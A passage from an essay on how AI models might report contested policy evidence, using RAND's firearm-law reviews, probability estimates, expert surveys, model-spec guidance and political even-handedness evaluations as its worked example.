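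The team had first tested its methods on imaginary laws. *Justify your model*, a set of slides by Schell, Morral and colleagues, describes how they took real state death rates, picked states and adoption dates at random, and added or removed deaths equivalent to 1,000 a year nationally. For imaginary laws with no effect, a common difference-in-differences regression produced a "statistically significant" effect 62 per cent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 per cent. The best model had few false alarms but only a 21 per cent chance of detecting a real change of 1,000 deaths, so a researcher who relied on significance tests would miss most laws with an effect of that size. *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) therefore recommends telling policymakers the range of possible effects and where the weight of evidence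 lies.

RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) gives both an estimate and a probability for each type of law. Child-access laws were associated with a 6 per cent fall in firearm deaths, with a 97 per cent probability that they reduce deaths. Right-to-carry and stand-your-ground laws were each associated with a 3 per cent rise, but the probability of an increase was 87 per cent for right-to-carry laws and 77 per cent for stand-your-ground laws. Having a child-access law and neither of the others was associated with 11 per cent fewer deaths than having both of the others and no child-access law, with a 98 per cent probability of a reduction.

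A follow-up on child-access laws shows why the team preferred probabilities. Cefalu, Schell and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating effects within nonlinear autoregressive models*, compared the 2020 model with a revised version. With the older model, deaths were 0.937 times what they would otherwise have been (95 per cent interval 0.871 to 1.008). With the revised model, they were 0.930 times that level (0.868 to 0.997). Only the second interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, so a reader who judged by statistical significance would have changed their verdict. Cefalu and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter. A rough calculation from the intervals puts the chance of a reduction at 96 per cent with the older model and 98 per cent with the revised one.

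Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, extended the work to ten policies and added controls for likely confounders. They estimated that loosening concealed-carry rules raised firearm deaths by 5 per cent, with an 84 per cent probability of an increase. That estimate combines shall-issue laws with permitless carry. The study also shows how a single label can hide differences in the strength of evidence. For firearm homicides, the 95 per cent intervals for waiting periods and for stand-your-ground laws were both consistent with no effect. But the probability that waiting periods reduced those deaths was 53 per cent, while the probability that stand-your-ground laws increased them was 91 per cent.

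Schell and colleagues say throughout the 2024 paper that these probabilities are all conditional on "the data, the model, and the priors". They do not account for the possibility that the model is wrong, for instance because of residual confounding. The model also assumes that a law has the same proportional effect in every state, and the data are too thin to check this. Almost every state that adopted permitless carry already had a stand-your-ground law, so nobody can tell whether one changes the effect of the other. The overall pattern held when the team tried other models and methods.

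Other researchers' models can give very different answers. The slides list published estimates of the effect of right-to-carry laws on murder, based on overlapping data. Converted to probabilities in the same rough way, these estimates put the chance of an increase at about 4 per cent in one paper and over 99 per cent in another. An assistant that reported "87 per cent" without saying that it depends on RAND's model would present RAND's confidence within that model as confidence about the world. The right figure is probably closer to 50 per cent, though nobody has a formula for how much closer.

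### Using expert opinion

One source of priors is people who have spent years studying the subject. RAND surveyed 95 gun-policy experts in 2016 and later expanded the group to the 173 described above, who split into a permissive and a restrictive camp. Morral, Schell and Tankard published the first edition of Smart and colleagues' survey in 2018. In that edition, the camps' median answers pointed in opposite directions on only 12 of 134 judgements about effects.

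The larger survey gave similar results. Smart and colleagues compared 190 pairs of median estimates. The two camps expected effects in opposite directions in six pairs, agreed on the direction or on there being no effect in 88, and in the other 96 one camp expected an effect and the other expected none. The median restrictive expert thought the average policy would change firearm homicides by 5.7 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the median permissive expert. The camps' estimates for child-access laws were among the closest. Their largest disagreement over direction was on eliminating gun-free zones, which the permissive camp expected to cut mass shootings by 10 per cent and the restrictive camp expected to increase them by 3 per cent.

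The assistant can use the 173 answers to run the calculation twice, once with each camp's expectations as the prior. If the new evidence puts both estimates on the same side of zero, the assistant can say so, and few findings would be more persuasive to a suspicious reader. Averaging all the answers would be a mistake, because the sample was not representative and the average would mostly reflect who was invited and replied.

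Schell and colleagues chose their 2024 prior, which made effects above about 20 per cent unlikely, because the surveyed experts expected effects within that range. But the survey's main response scale ran only from a 20 per cent fall to a 20 per cent rise, because RAND's researchers doubted that experts would expect larger effects. Respondents could choose something more extreme, and did so in 1.7 per cent of ratings, but Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may have pulled answers towards the middle. The prior may therefore partly reflect what RAND's researchers assumed when they designed the survey. Schell and colleagues also ran their model with uninformative priors, which is the right check for this problem.

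The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, run from the University of Chicago, regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. When it asked whether a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34 per cent agreed, 32 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent were uncertain. Weighting the answers by confidence changed the split to 40, 38 and 22 per cent. The more confident economists were more willing to take a side but just as divided. Even so, 47 per cent of the economists thought the increase would be desirable on balance, and 11 per cent disagreed.

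An assistant can report a vote like this, but should not turn "34 per cent agreed" into a 34 per cent probability, because an economist can be very confident that the answer is uncertain. The votes also depend on adverbs such as "substantially". When asked whether a $15 minimum would leave employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower", Richard Schmalensee of MIT replied, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." William Nordhaus of Yale put the fall at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. These comments are more useful than a tally because they separate direction from size. Since September 2022 the Clark Center has tried to separate the two in its questions, using "measurable" for an effect whose direction is clear and "substantial" for one large enough to matter.

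### Scoring a probability

A great attraction of probabilities is that people can check them. The standard measure is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so permanent hedging earns a mediocre score.

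The rule also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and the same as the score for a forecast of 50 per cent. Forecasts that use "may" or "probably" cannot be scored this way unless somebody first assigns numbers to those words.

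The score cannot be computed without a value for o. Unlike a rain forecast, which can be checked the next day, RAND's 97 per cent probability that child-access laws reduce deaths can never be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the laws. An assistant could give probabilities for the effects of hundreds of past policies and face no penalty for any of them. This is the most serious objection to the second view, since a number that nobody can check may sound more scientific than the word it replaces.

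One reply is to test the method on data where researchers already know the true effect. In a simulation, Cefalu and colleagues gave 15 randomly chosen states an imaginary law that cut firearm deaths by about 10 per cent, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. Their preferred model recovered the effect almost exactly on average. A model that coded the law in the usual way missed nearly all of it. Tests like this can expose a bad method before anyone uses it on a real law. But the researchers assigned the imaginary laws at random, so the tests can't show whether the method copes with real differences between states that pass gun laws and states that don't.

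Another reply is to ask about something that will resolve, such as the result of a finished but unpublished evaluation. The assistant can state a probability that the estimated effect will be above zero, or within a given range, and receive a Brier score when the evaluation is published.

Language models are good at a similar task, predicting the results of experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social-science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, which matters because a model might have memorised published results. Models have also predicted the results of economic field experiments, but less accurately on sensitive subjects such as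 gender, ethnicity and social norms.

The evidence has grown since. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whose title says that large language models can predict the results of social science experiments. It also cites a July report that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, on the forecasting test ForecastBench. GPT-4 is far weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026, so the early results probably understate what assistants can now do.

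Most of this evidence concerns questions quite different from the effects of shall-issue laws. In many social-science experiments, participants read a message and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas a gun law works through police, courts and gun owners over several years. The reported blind spots also overlap with the most disputed policy subjects. And a model's predictions can correlate highly with real results without being calibrated. For example, a model could rank ten policies correctly while doubling the size of every effect.

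If studies of shall-issue laws share a bias, an assistant could score well on unpublished evaluations by predicting the biased results and still be wrong about the laws' effects. Forecasts of large randomised trials are a better test, because trial results are usually closer to the true effect, but there are few such trials of laws. A published record of forecasting them would give readers some reason to trust an assistant when it says "about 80 per cent" about an older policy. The assistant should still say which studies and assumptions the 80 per cent depends on, and how much the probability would change if a reader rejected them.

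## Third view: describe the disagreement and withhold a verdict

On the third view, an assistant should explain who disagrees about a policy's effects and why, and leave the person asking to weigh the arguments. It should not put the chance that shall-issue laws raise violent crime at "about 80 per cent", for example, because that takes a side even if the assistant lists its assumptions carefully. The best case for this view is based on how many people consult the same assistant and on who is entitled to settle a political question, so it would still have some force if the assistant read research better than most economists do.

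### One adviser for millions of people

Suppose 100 columnists each estimate how much a gun law changes crime, and each is typically wrong by an invented figure of 10 percentage points, independently of the others. If readers are spread evenly among them, the errors mostly cancel, and the readers' average belief will typically be wrong by only about 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point. If all those readers instead ask one assistant that is as accurate as a columnist, their average belief will typically be wrong by the full 10 points. The assistant would have to be ten times as accurate as a columnist to leave the average belief no worse. Real columnists copy one another, so the benefit of having many is smaller, but this is why a verdict that would be harmless in a newspaper might do harm when it comes from an assistant.

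The errors may also favour one political side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions several studies in which people generally judged the major chatbots' answers to be slightly left of centre. How large that lean is and whether it affects factual answers are separate questions, but an assistant can't rule out bias in its own judgement just by examining that judgement. Withholding a verdict removes one place where the bias could enter.

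The remaining argument is about political legitimacy. Voters live with the laws they choose, and they can vote out a legislator but not a language model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that control over AI should not be concentrated in a few hands.

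Legitimacy is a good reason for an assistant not to tell people to repeal a law, but a much weaker reason not to tell them what the law does. RAND is unelected too, and voters lose no authority when they learn that a law probably raises violent crime, since they can still support it as a matter of right. The argument from scale applies to findings as well as recommendations, but it also counts against withholding a verdict. If the assistant describes a question as open when the evidence clearly leans one way, it misleads the same millions of people. OpenAI accepts a version of this point, saying that a refusal to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

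### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's 2025 edition separates factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws and views without taking a stance. It should still say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several serious perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". When there is no valid opposing view, it should avoid "false neutrality".

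Under the same edition's honesty rules, the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a gun owner and a gun-control campaigner should get the same account of shall-issue laws. The assistant should also be forthright about uncertainty. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

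OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which arise when a user asks why a law worked before anyone has established that it did. On 29 October it published the edition now in force, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as organised around five values. Two bear on disputed evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Objectivity is still the default. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular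 viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it has guessed what the user would like.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases, which include questions about the effects of disputed laws.

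Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Anthropic adds that this does not excuse false balance. The reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is truly ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Its confidence should also follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body. This advice conflicts with the first view, under which an assistant would treat a published grade as final.

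In a later post about elections, Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, so that people can reach their own conclusions. But someone who examines two arguments with equal rigour may well find that one is much weaker.

### Where reticence ends and accuracy begins

Both developers handle the extremes well. An assistant should not tell a user whether the right to carry a gun outweighs a small rise in crime, and it should not pretend that the shape of the Earth is in dispute. But OpenAI divides questions into factual and moral ones, with no separate category for factual questions whose answers are contested, such as whether shall-issue laws raise violent crime. For these, the assistant has to rely on the instruction to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence, and these two measures can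 conflict. Many legislators accepted the claim that shall-issue laws deter crime, yet RAND gives its top rating to evidence that the laws increase firearm violence. OpenAI does not say which measure should prevail when a popular claim has weak support.

OpenAI's sample answer on taxes illustrates the problem. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved reply in the 2025 edition says that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that some people think them fairer, while opponents suggest they could discourage investment or drive wealth abroad. It concludes that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic impact and values. Declining to recommend a tax rate is reasonable, but the reply also makes several claims about policy effects without giving their sizes or indicating which have good evidence. "Could discourage investment" would fit a trivial effect or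 a disastrous one, so the reply doesn't help a reader weigh the arguments.

A better rule would have the assistant withhold only the value judgement. It would not say whether the tax is fair, but it would say how much revenue similar increases have raised and how strong the evidence for that figure is. The assistant can also be accurate or inaccurate about the state of the evidence on a contested effect. "Researchers disagree" may be true whether nearly all the credible estimates point one way or they are evenly split. Leaving out that difference would materially change what the reader understands, and OpenAI defines doing so deliberately as a lie of omission.

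Anthropic's comparison with a civil servant supports the same division. A good official tells a minister what a policy would probably do and then carries out the minister's decision. Officials who reported only that economists had various opinions would be less useful than their colleagues and no more neutral.

### Can a score for even-handedness detect false balance?

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that gave models pairs of requests differing only in the political side they came from. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, humour and analysis. Other AI models graded the replies on whether the two sides received help of similar quality, whether the replies acknowledged counterarguments, and whether the model refused. A model would do badly on the main measure if it wrote three full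 paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in this comparison, so the method matters more now than the ranking.

The graders differed somewhat on what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which both sides received helpful answers but one answer was noticeably clearer or more persuasive. Claude, as grader, marked these pairs as uneven. Anthropic concluded that Claude may give more weight than the GPT grader to whether the two answers are comparable in substance and presentation.

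OpenAI had published its own evaluation a month earlier. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. Graders looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. That last figure is weak evidence about answers to policy questions, because it is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics. In 2026 OpenAI added broader tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a measure of how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole.

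Paired requests are a good way to find favouritism. If an assistant writes a lively essay for gun control and a grudging one against it, the user who wanted the second essay has a fair complaint. But the score compares the two replies only with each other, not with the strength of the evidence. An assistant that wrote equally polished essays for a round Earth and a flat one would get full marks. The test can even penalise accuracy. If research supports one side much better, an honest essay for the other side will have less evidence to cite, and a grader may record the difference as bias. Axios mentions studies in which models that focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased because the facts favoured one side.

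OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage is more relevant, since it applies only where several perspectives are legitimate. But the grader has to decide which perspectives are legitimate, and that is a large part of the dispute over a policy's effects. An assistant can therefore get a low bias score without describing the balance of evidence correctly.

A test for false balance would need to vary the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. Researchers could give an assistant an invented review in which ten sound studies find that a gun law raised crime, then the same review with every result reversed. The assistant's wording should be equally strong both times. They could then keep the direction fixed and replace the ten sound studies with two poor ones, which should make the wording weaker. An assistant that favoured gun control would fail the reversal test. One that always replied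 "experts disagree" would pass it but fail the second test. If developers publish only results from tests like the first, an assistant that always hedges will score as well as a fair one.

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

Anthropic released its test during what Fortune (2025) described as an intensifying campaign by the Trump administration against "woke AI". In July 2025 the president had signed an executive order setting two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion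 as an example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Axios reported that the Office of Management and Budget had until 20 November 2025 to tell agencies how to buy models that meet these standards. The office issued its guidance on 11 December. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model was trained and tested. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. The order covers federal purchases and does not regulate what a company's public chatbot may say, but the same companies serve both markets. According to Axios, technology firms had begun adjusting their policies in response to Republican complaints before the order.

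Read literally, the truth-seeking principle suits contested policy effects fairly well. Research on shall-issue laws is incomplete and contradictory, so an assistant should say so, but the principle doesn't require it to treat the two sides as equally supported. It is harder to decide what breaches the neutrality principle because, as Axios points out, there is no consensus on what counts as political bias in an AI system. If the evidence on some law favours the left, an official could regard an accurate summary as truth-seeking or as partisan, and a vendor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to choose a blander one. The government, as the buyer, also has a stake in the answers, since many of the policies people ask about are its own. The argument from legitimacy was first a concern about developers shaping public opinion, but it applies at least as strongly to a government that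 does so through its contracts.

### When the evidence is unequal

Critics of the third view say that presenting both sides without a verdict misleads people whenever one side has better evidence. Altman and Bland describe an example from medicine, the trials of clot-dissolving drugs. A careful account of the disagreement would have set the few trials that found a statistically significant benefit against the many that did not, and most readers would have concluded that the drugs probably didn't work. However hard they thought about the two sides, they could not have learned that the drugs reduced deaths unless someone combined the trials and told them the result.

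Similarly, few voters can judge whether a synthetic control is a good match or whether ten studies are really ten analyses of the same data. An assistant that gives them the arguments without a verdict leaves them to decide on other grounds, most likely their existing allegiance. That risk is clear enough without experiments, though finding out what people actually take from two-sided accounts requires them.

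Proponents can reply that an assistant can describe a disagreement without giving each side equal space. OpenAI asks for attention in proportion to the evidence, and Anthropic rejects false balance. Proponents can add that critics are too quick to assume they know which way the evidence leans. Published estimates of the effect of shall-issue laws on murder point in opposite directions, even though they use overlapping data. An assistant that picks one of them gives everyone who asks the kind of verdict the third view warns against.

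The reply succeeds against the charge that the third view *requires* false balance, but it makes a large concession, because an assistant must judge the evidence before it can divide attention in proportion to it. The assistant must also choose which studies to mention and whose criticism to take seriously. Withholding a verdict hides these judgements from the reader without removing them, and a bias in them would be harder to spot than a bias in a stated probability.

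One way to meet both concerns is to give conditional verdicts and attribute the ratings to the people who made them. For shall-issue laws, an assistant might say:

> RAND, which reviews research on gun policy, gives its highest evidence rating to the finding that these laws increase firearm violence. Some researchers dispute this, mainly because the result depends on how you estimate what crime would have been without the law. The laws probably do harm if you accept the methods RAND considers most reliable, but the question is still open if you think those methods can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other differences between states.

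The assistant has taken no side of its own here, but its answer clearly doesn't present the evidence as evenly balanced. It also tells readers which assumption they would have to reject to reach a different conclusion. The approach works only if the assistant chooses the right reviewers to quote and the disagreement that really matters. A legislator who has to vote tomorrow may still need the verdict that the assistant withholds.

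## Does grading work on policy research? The firearm-law reviews

An assistant that quotes RAND on shall-issue laws repeats a judgement that RAND's reviewers reached by a published procedure. RAND published five editions of its firearm-law review between 2018 and 2026, so the review is a good test of whether grading suits policy research. But its labels are easy to misread, and its rating of the evidence on shall-issue laws and homicide rose from "inconclusive" to the highest rating in three years.

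### How the reviewers reach a rating

The first edition, *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), covered 13 classes of law and eight outcomes, including suicide, violent crime, hunting and the gun industry. The reviewers rejected studies that offered only a correlation, such as a finding that states with a certain law had fewer firearm suicides in a single year. They based these decisions on each study's methods, regardless of its findings.

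*Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws* (Smart, Barnes-Proby and colleagues, 2023), a review by RAND researchers, describes the later rules in more detail. A study needs data from before and after the law changed and a comparison group that was not exposed to it. When the team updated its search in March 2023, 13 databases returned 5,214 records. The team discarded more than half as irrelevant, screened the titles and abstracts of the rest, read 95 studies in full and kept 30.

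The reviewers then check whether each study failed to adjust for confounders, covered too few states or years, misclassified laws or had missing data. They also look for overfitting (a model so flexible that it matches chance patterns), unreliable standard errors, and results that change when the model does. Many of these checks come from ROBINS-I, which Smart and colleagues simplified. The reviewers don't average the results, because nearly all the studies use the same or similar data and an average would treat repeated analyses of the same deaths as independent evidence.

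The 2018 edition gives these rules for each rating:

| Rating | What the reviewers must find |
|---|---|
| No studies | No qualifying study of the law's effect on the outcome |
| Inconclusive | Inconsistent results from comparably rigorous studies, or a single study with only an uncertain or suggestive effect |
| Limited | A significant effect in at least one study without serious methodological problems, even if other studies found only uncertain or suggestive effects |
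| Moderate | Significant effects in the same direction in two or more studies, and no contradictory evidence from others with equivalent or strong methods |
| Supportive | Suggestive or significant effects in the same direction in at least three studies, using at least two independent data sets, or an effect in a rigorous experiment |

A "suggestive" result leans one way without reaching statistical significance. The rule for the top rating, "supportive", is oddly looser in two respects than the rule for "moderate", the rating below it. Three suggestive results can earn "supportive", while "moderate" requires significant ones, and only the rule for "moderate" mentions contradictory evidence. The final rating is a consensus judgement, so the reviewers can presumably refuse to give the top rating to three weak studies. An assistant that applied the written rules mechanically to abstracts would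 lack that safeguard.

The rules also depend on counting significant results, which is risky when many teams study the same question. Suppose a law has no effect and ten independent teams each test it with the usual 5 per cent false positive rate. The chance that at least one team finds a significant effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and one such finding is enough for a "limited" rating if the other results are uncertain. Schell and colleagues tested models used on gun laws with imaginary laws and found that many produce false positives far more than 5 per cent of the time. RAND researchers Murphy and Morral (2026) warn in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that with so few states and such rare outcomes, a significant estimate may exaggerate the true effect or even have the wrong sign.

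Requiring two independent data sets for the top rating helps, but less than it might seem. Police records and death certificates count violence separately, so a recording error in one should not affect the other. But they cover the same fifty states and the same adoption dates, so a crime wave that happened to hit the states that kept the old permit rules would make shall-issue laws look beneficial in both data sets.

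### A ranking within one field

The ratings in the 2018 edition compare the strength of evidence across research on gun policy. The reviewers wrote that the ratings are "not any rating of our absolute confidence in the reported effects", an important caveat that is easy to miss. They gave their top label to the finding that child-access laws reduce self-inflicted injuries, but warned that the evidence was not comparable to that in more developed fields of social science. They called the whole field's evidence very limited compared with the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

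A rating also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A law that cut firearm deaths by a few percent could save more than 1,000 lives a year, and researchers might still struggle to detect the effect. A rating of "limited evidence" is therefore compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

The word "supportive" can also be misread. It means that the evidence supports a particular conclusion, which may be that the law does harm. Someone who hears that "RAND found supportive evidence on shall-issue laws" could easily think that RAND had endorsed them. An assistant should never quote the label without the finding it belongs to.

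RAND also makes recommendations, which a relative rating can't justify on its own, because the best evidence in a weak field might still be too poor to act on. When RAND advises states to consider adopting child-access laws, its researchers must also have judged that the evidence is good enough in absolute terms. That judgement may well be sound, but it isn't part of the rating.

### The ratings in the final edition

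RAND released the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review on 29 January 2026. It covers 18 types of policy and, by RAND's count, 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first edition. The fullest public summary, Napoletano (2026), *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, gives the period covered as 1995 to the end of 2024. The ratings for bans on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines come from passages quoted in *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), published by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

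| Law | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access prevention | Fewer firearm suicides, unintentional shootings and firearm homicides among young people | Supportive |
| Stand-your-ground | More total homicides and firearm homicides | Supportive |
| Shall-issue | More total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
| Shall-issue | More assaults | Moderate |
| Permit-to-purchase (a buyer needs a licence) | Fewer total homicides and firearm homicides | Limited |
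| Red-flag (a court can temporarily remove a dangerous person's guns) | Fewer total suicides and firearm suicides | Limited |
| High-capacity magazine ban | Fewer mass shootings and deaths in them | Limited |
| Assault-weapon ban | Any change in homicides or mass shootings | Inconclusive |

A single law can have different ratings for different outcomes. Magazine bans have a "limited" rating for mass shootings, but RAND found the evidence on total and firearm homicides inconclusive. In 2024 red-flag laws had a "limited" rating for suicide, while researchers could not say with any confidence whether they reduced mass shootings or firearm homicides. Rosanna Smart, who oversees the reviews, told The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, that these laws were "almost frustrating to include", because states apply them so differently that it is hard to predict their effect in the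 next state to pass one.

Other reviewers don't always agree with RAND. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies that use that method, finds "compelling evidence" that licensing all buyers prevents firearm deaths. RAND calls the evidence that such laws reduce homicides "limited", although its January release reported increased confidence in it. The conclusions differ partly because firearm deaths include suicides and partly because the reviews cover different studies. An assistant that found only one of these reviews would express quite different confidence depending on which one it found.

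An NRA-ILA article shows how a careful rating can turn into a false claim. It correctly quotes RAND's finding that the evidence on assault-weapon bans is inconclusive, but ends by referring to "the observed inefficacy" of bans on both assault weapons and magazines. RAND's reviewers could not tell whether assault-weapon bans work, and they found some evidence of fewer mass shootings under magazine bans. An assistant summarising the article would need to check its conclusion against the passages it quotes to avoid repeating the error.

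### From inconclusive to supportive in three years

None of the first edition's conclusions about particular laws concerned concealed carry. In the second edition, RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), the reviewers found limited evidence that shall-issue laws increase violent crime and rated the evidence on homicides inconclusive. In January 2023 they gave their top rating to the evidence that these laws increase firearm violence, including homicides.

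The review had grown from 123 studies to 152, and RAND attributed the higher ratings for eight policies to the new research. Under the 2018 rules, a few new studies that agree can move a finding from "inconclusive" to "supportive", so a jump of that size is less dramatic than it sounds. But because ratings can change this way, a statement of RAND's view is reliable only if it includes a date.

An assistant can give an outdated rating because language models learn from old articles as well as new ones. If it learned mainly from articles written in 2020, it would tell a user that RAND considers the evidence on shall-issue laws and homicide inconclusive, which was RAND's rating then but no longer is. RAND's own pages can also be out of date. The web page for the first edition, by Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018), lists the editions that replaced it only up to the fourth, from July 2024.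 RAND has also given different counts of the studies in the first edition, 63 in 2020 and 67 in 2026.

An assistant should therefore look for the latest edition before quoting a rating, and give the year. It should also apply each rating only to the law that RAND rated. If a user asks about dropping permit requirements altogether, for example, the assistant should not answer with the "supportive" rating for shall-issue laws. In 2020 the reviewers found only inconclusive evidence on permitless carry, and the 2026 findings that Napoletano reports include limited evidence linking it to more fatal police shootings.

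The final edition will also go out of date. It includes nothing published after 2024, and RAND has no sixth edition scheduled, so by late 2026 an assistant that relies on it will be almost two years behind the research.

### What GRADE would make of the same evidence

Under GRADE, the evidence would get a much weaker rating. The rating below is an illustration, not the work of a review team, and uses the 2024 estimate by Schell and colleagues that looser concealed-carry laws increase firearm deaths by 5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 4 per cent decrease to a 15 per cent increase.

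The evidence comes from comparisons between states, so its rating would normally start at low, and an increase of 5 per cent is far too small to raise it. The interval extends from a 4 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise, so reviewers asking whether there is any increase at all would lower the rating one level for imprecision, to very low. A more generous team might decide that the other studies agree well enough to make up for one wide interval, and leave the rating at low. GRADE's standard wording for a low rating would be that shall-issue laws "may increase" firearm deaths, and for a very low rating that the evidence is "very uncertain". RAND gives its highest rating to closely related findings.

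Both ratings can be right because the two scales measure different things. RAND's reviewers compare the evidence on one gun law with the evidence on others. Reviewers using GRADE judge how sure anyone can be that the estimate is on the correct side of a threshold, and they use the same scale for a gun law as for a heart drug. If a field has no randomised trials, a medical reviewer might well call even its best-supported finding uncertain.

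Each scale also obscures some differences in the evidence. Schell and colleagues estimated that child-access laws multiply firearm deaths by 0.94, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.00. Under GRADE, that evidence would also start at low, with no reason to raise it. GRADE would therefore be a poor way to separate the best research on gun laws from the mediocre, which RAND's scale does reasonably well. But RAND's top label, "supportive", covers laws with rather different probabilities of an effect. In the same model, the probability that child-access laws reduce firearm deaths was 98 per cent, while the probabilities that stand-your-ground and looser concealed-carry laws increase them were 86 and 84 per cent. Waiting periods, for which RAND's best ratings are only "moderate", had an 86 per cent probability of reducing deaths. These figures cover all firearm deaths, whereas the ratings apply to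 narrower outcomes, so they don't show that any rating is wrong, but they do show that "supportive" can't substitute for a probability.

An assistant can avoid the conflict by explaining what the label compares:

In its 2026 review, RAND gave its top rating, "supportive", to the finding that shall-issue laws increase homicides and violent crime. The finding is therefore among the best supported in research on gun laws. It is still much less certain than a result from large randomised trials, because states chose whether to pass these laws and the estimated effects are fairly small.

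If the user wants to know how small the effect is, the assistant can give Schell and colleagues' estimate with its interval, and mention that the estimate covers all firearm deaths and combines shall-issue laws with permitless carry.

### The 2004 committee and its dissenter

Counting how many estimates agree can mislead reviewers, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, published *Firearms and Violence*, a review by a committee of academics. RAND's reviewers later built on it. The committee examined the economist John Lott's claim that right-to-carry laws reduce crime. It reran some of the analyses and found that the results changed with the years covered and the control variables. The committee concluded that it could not tell from the evidence whether the laws raised or lowered crime.

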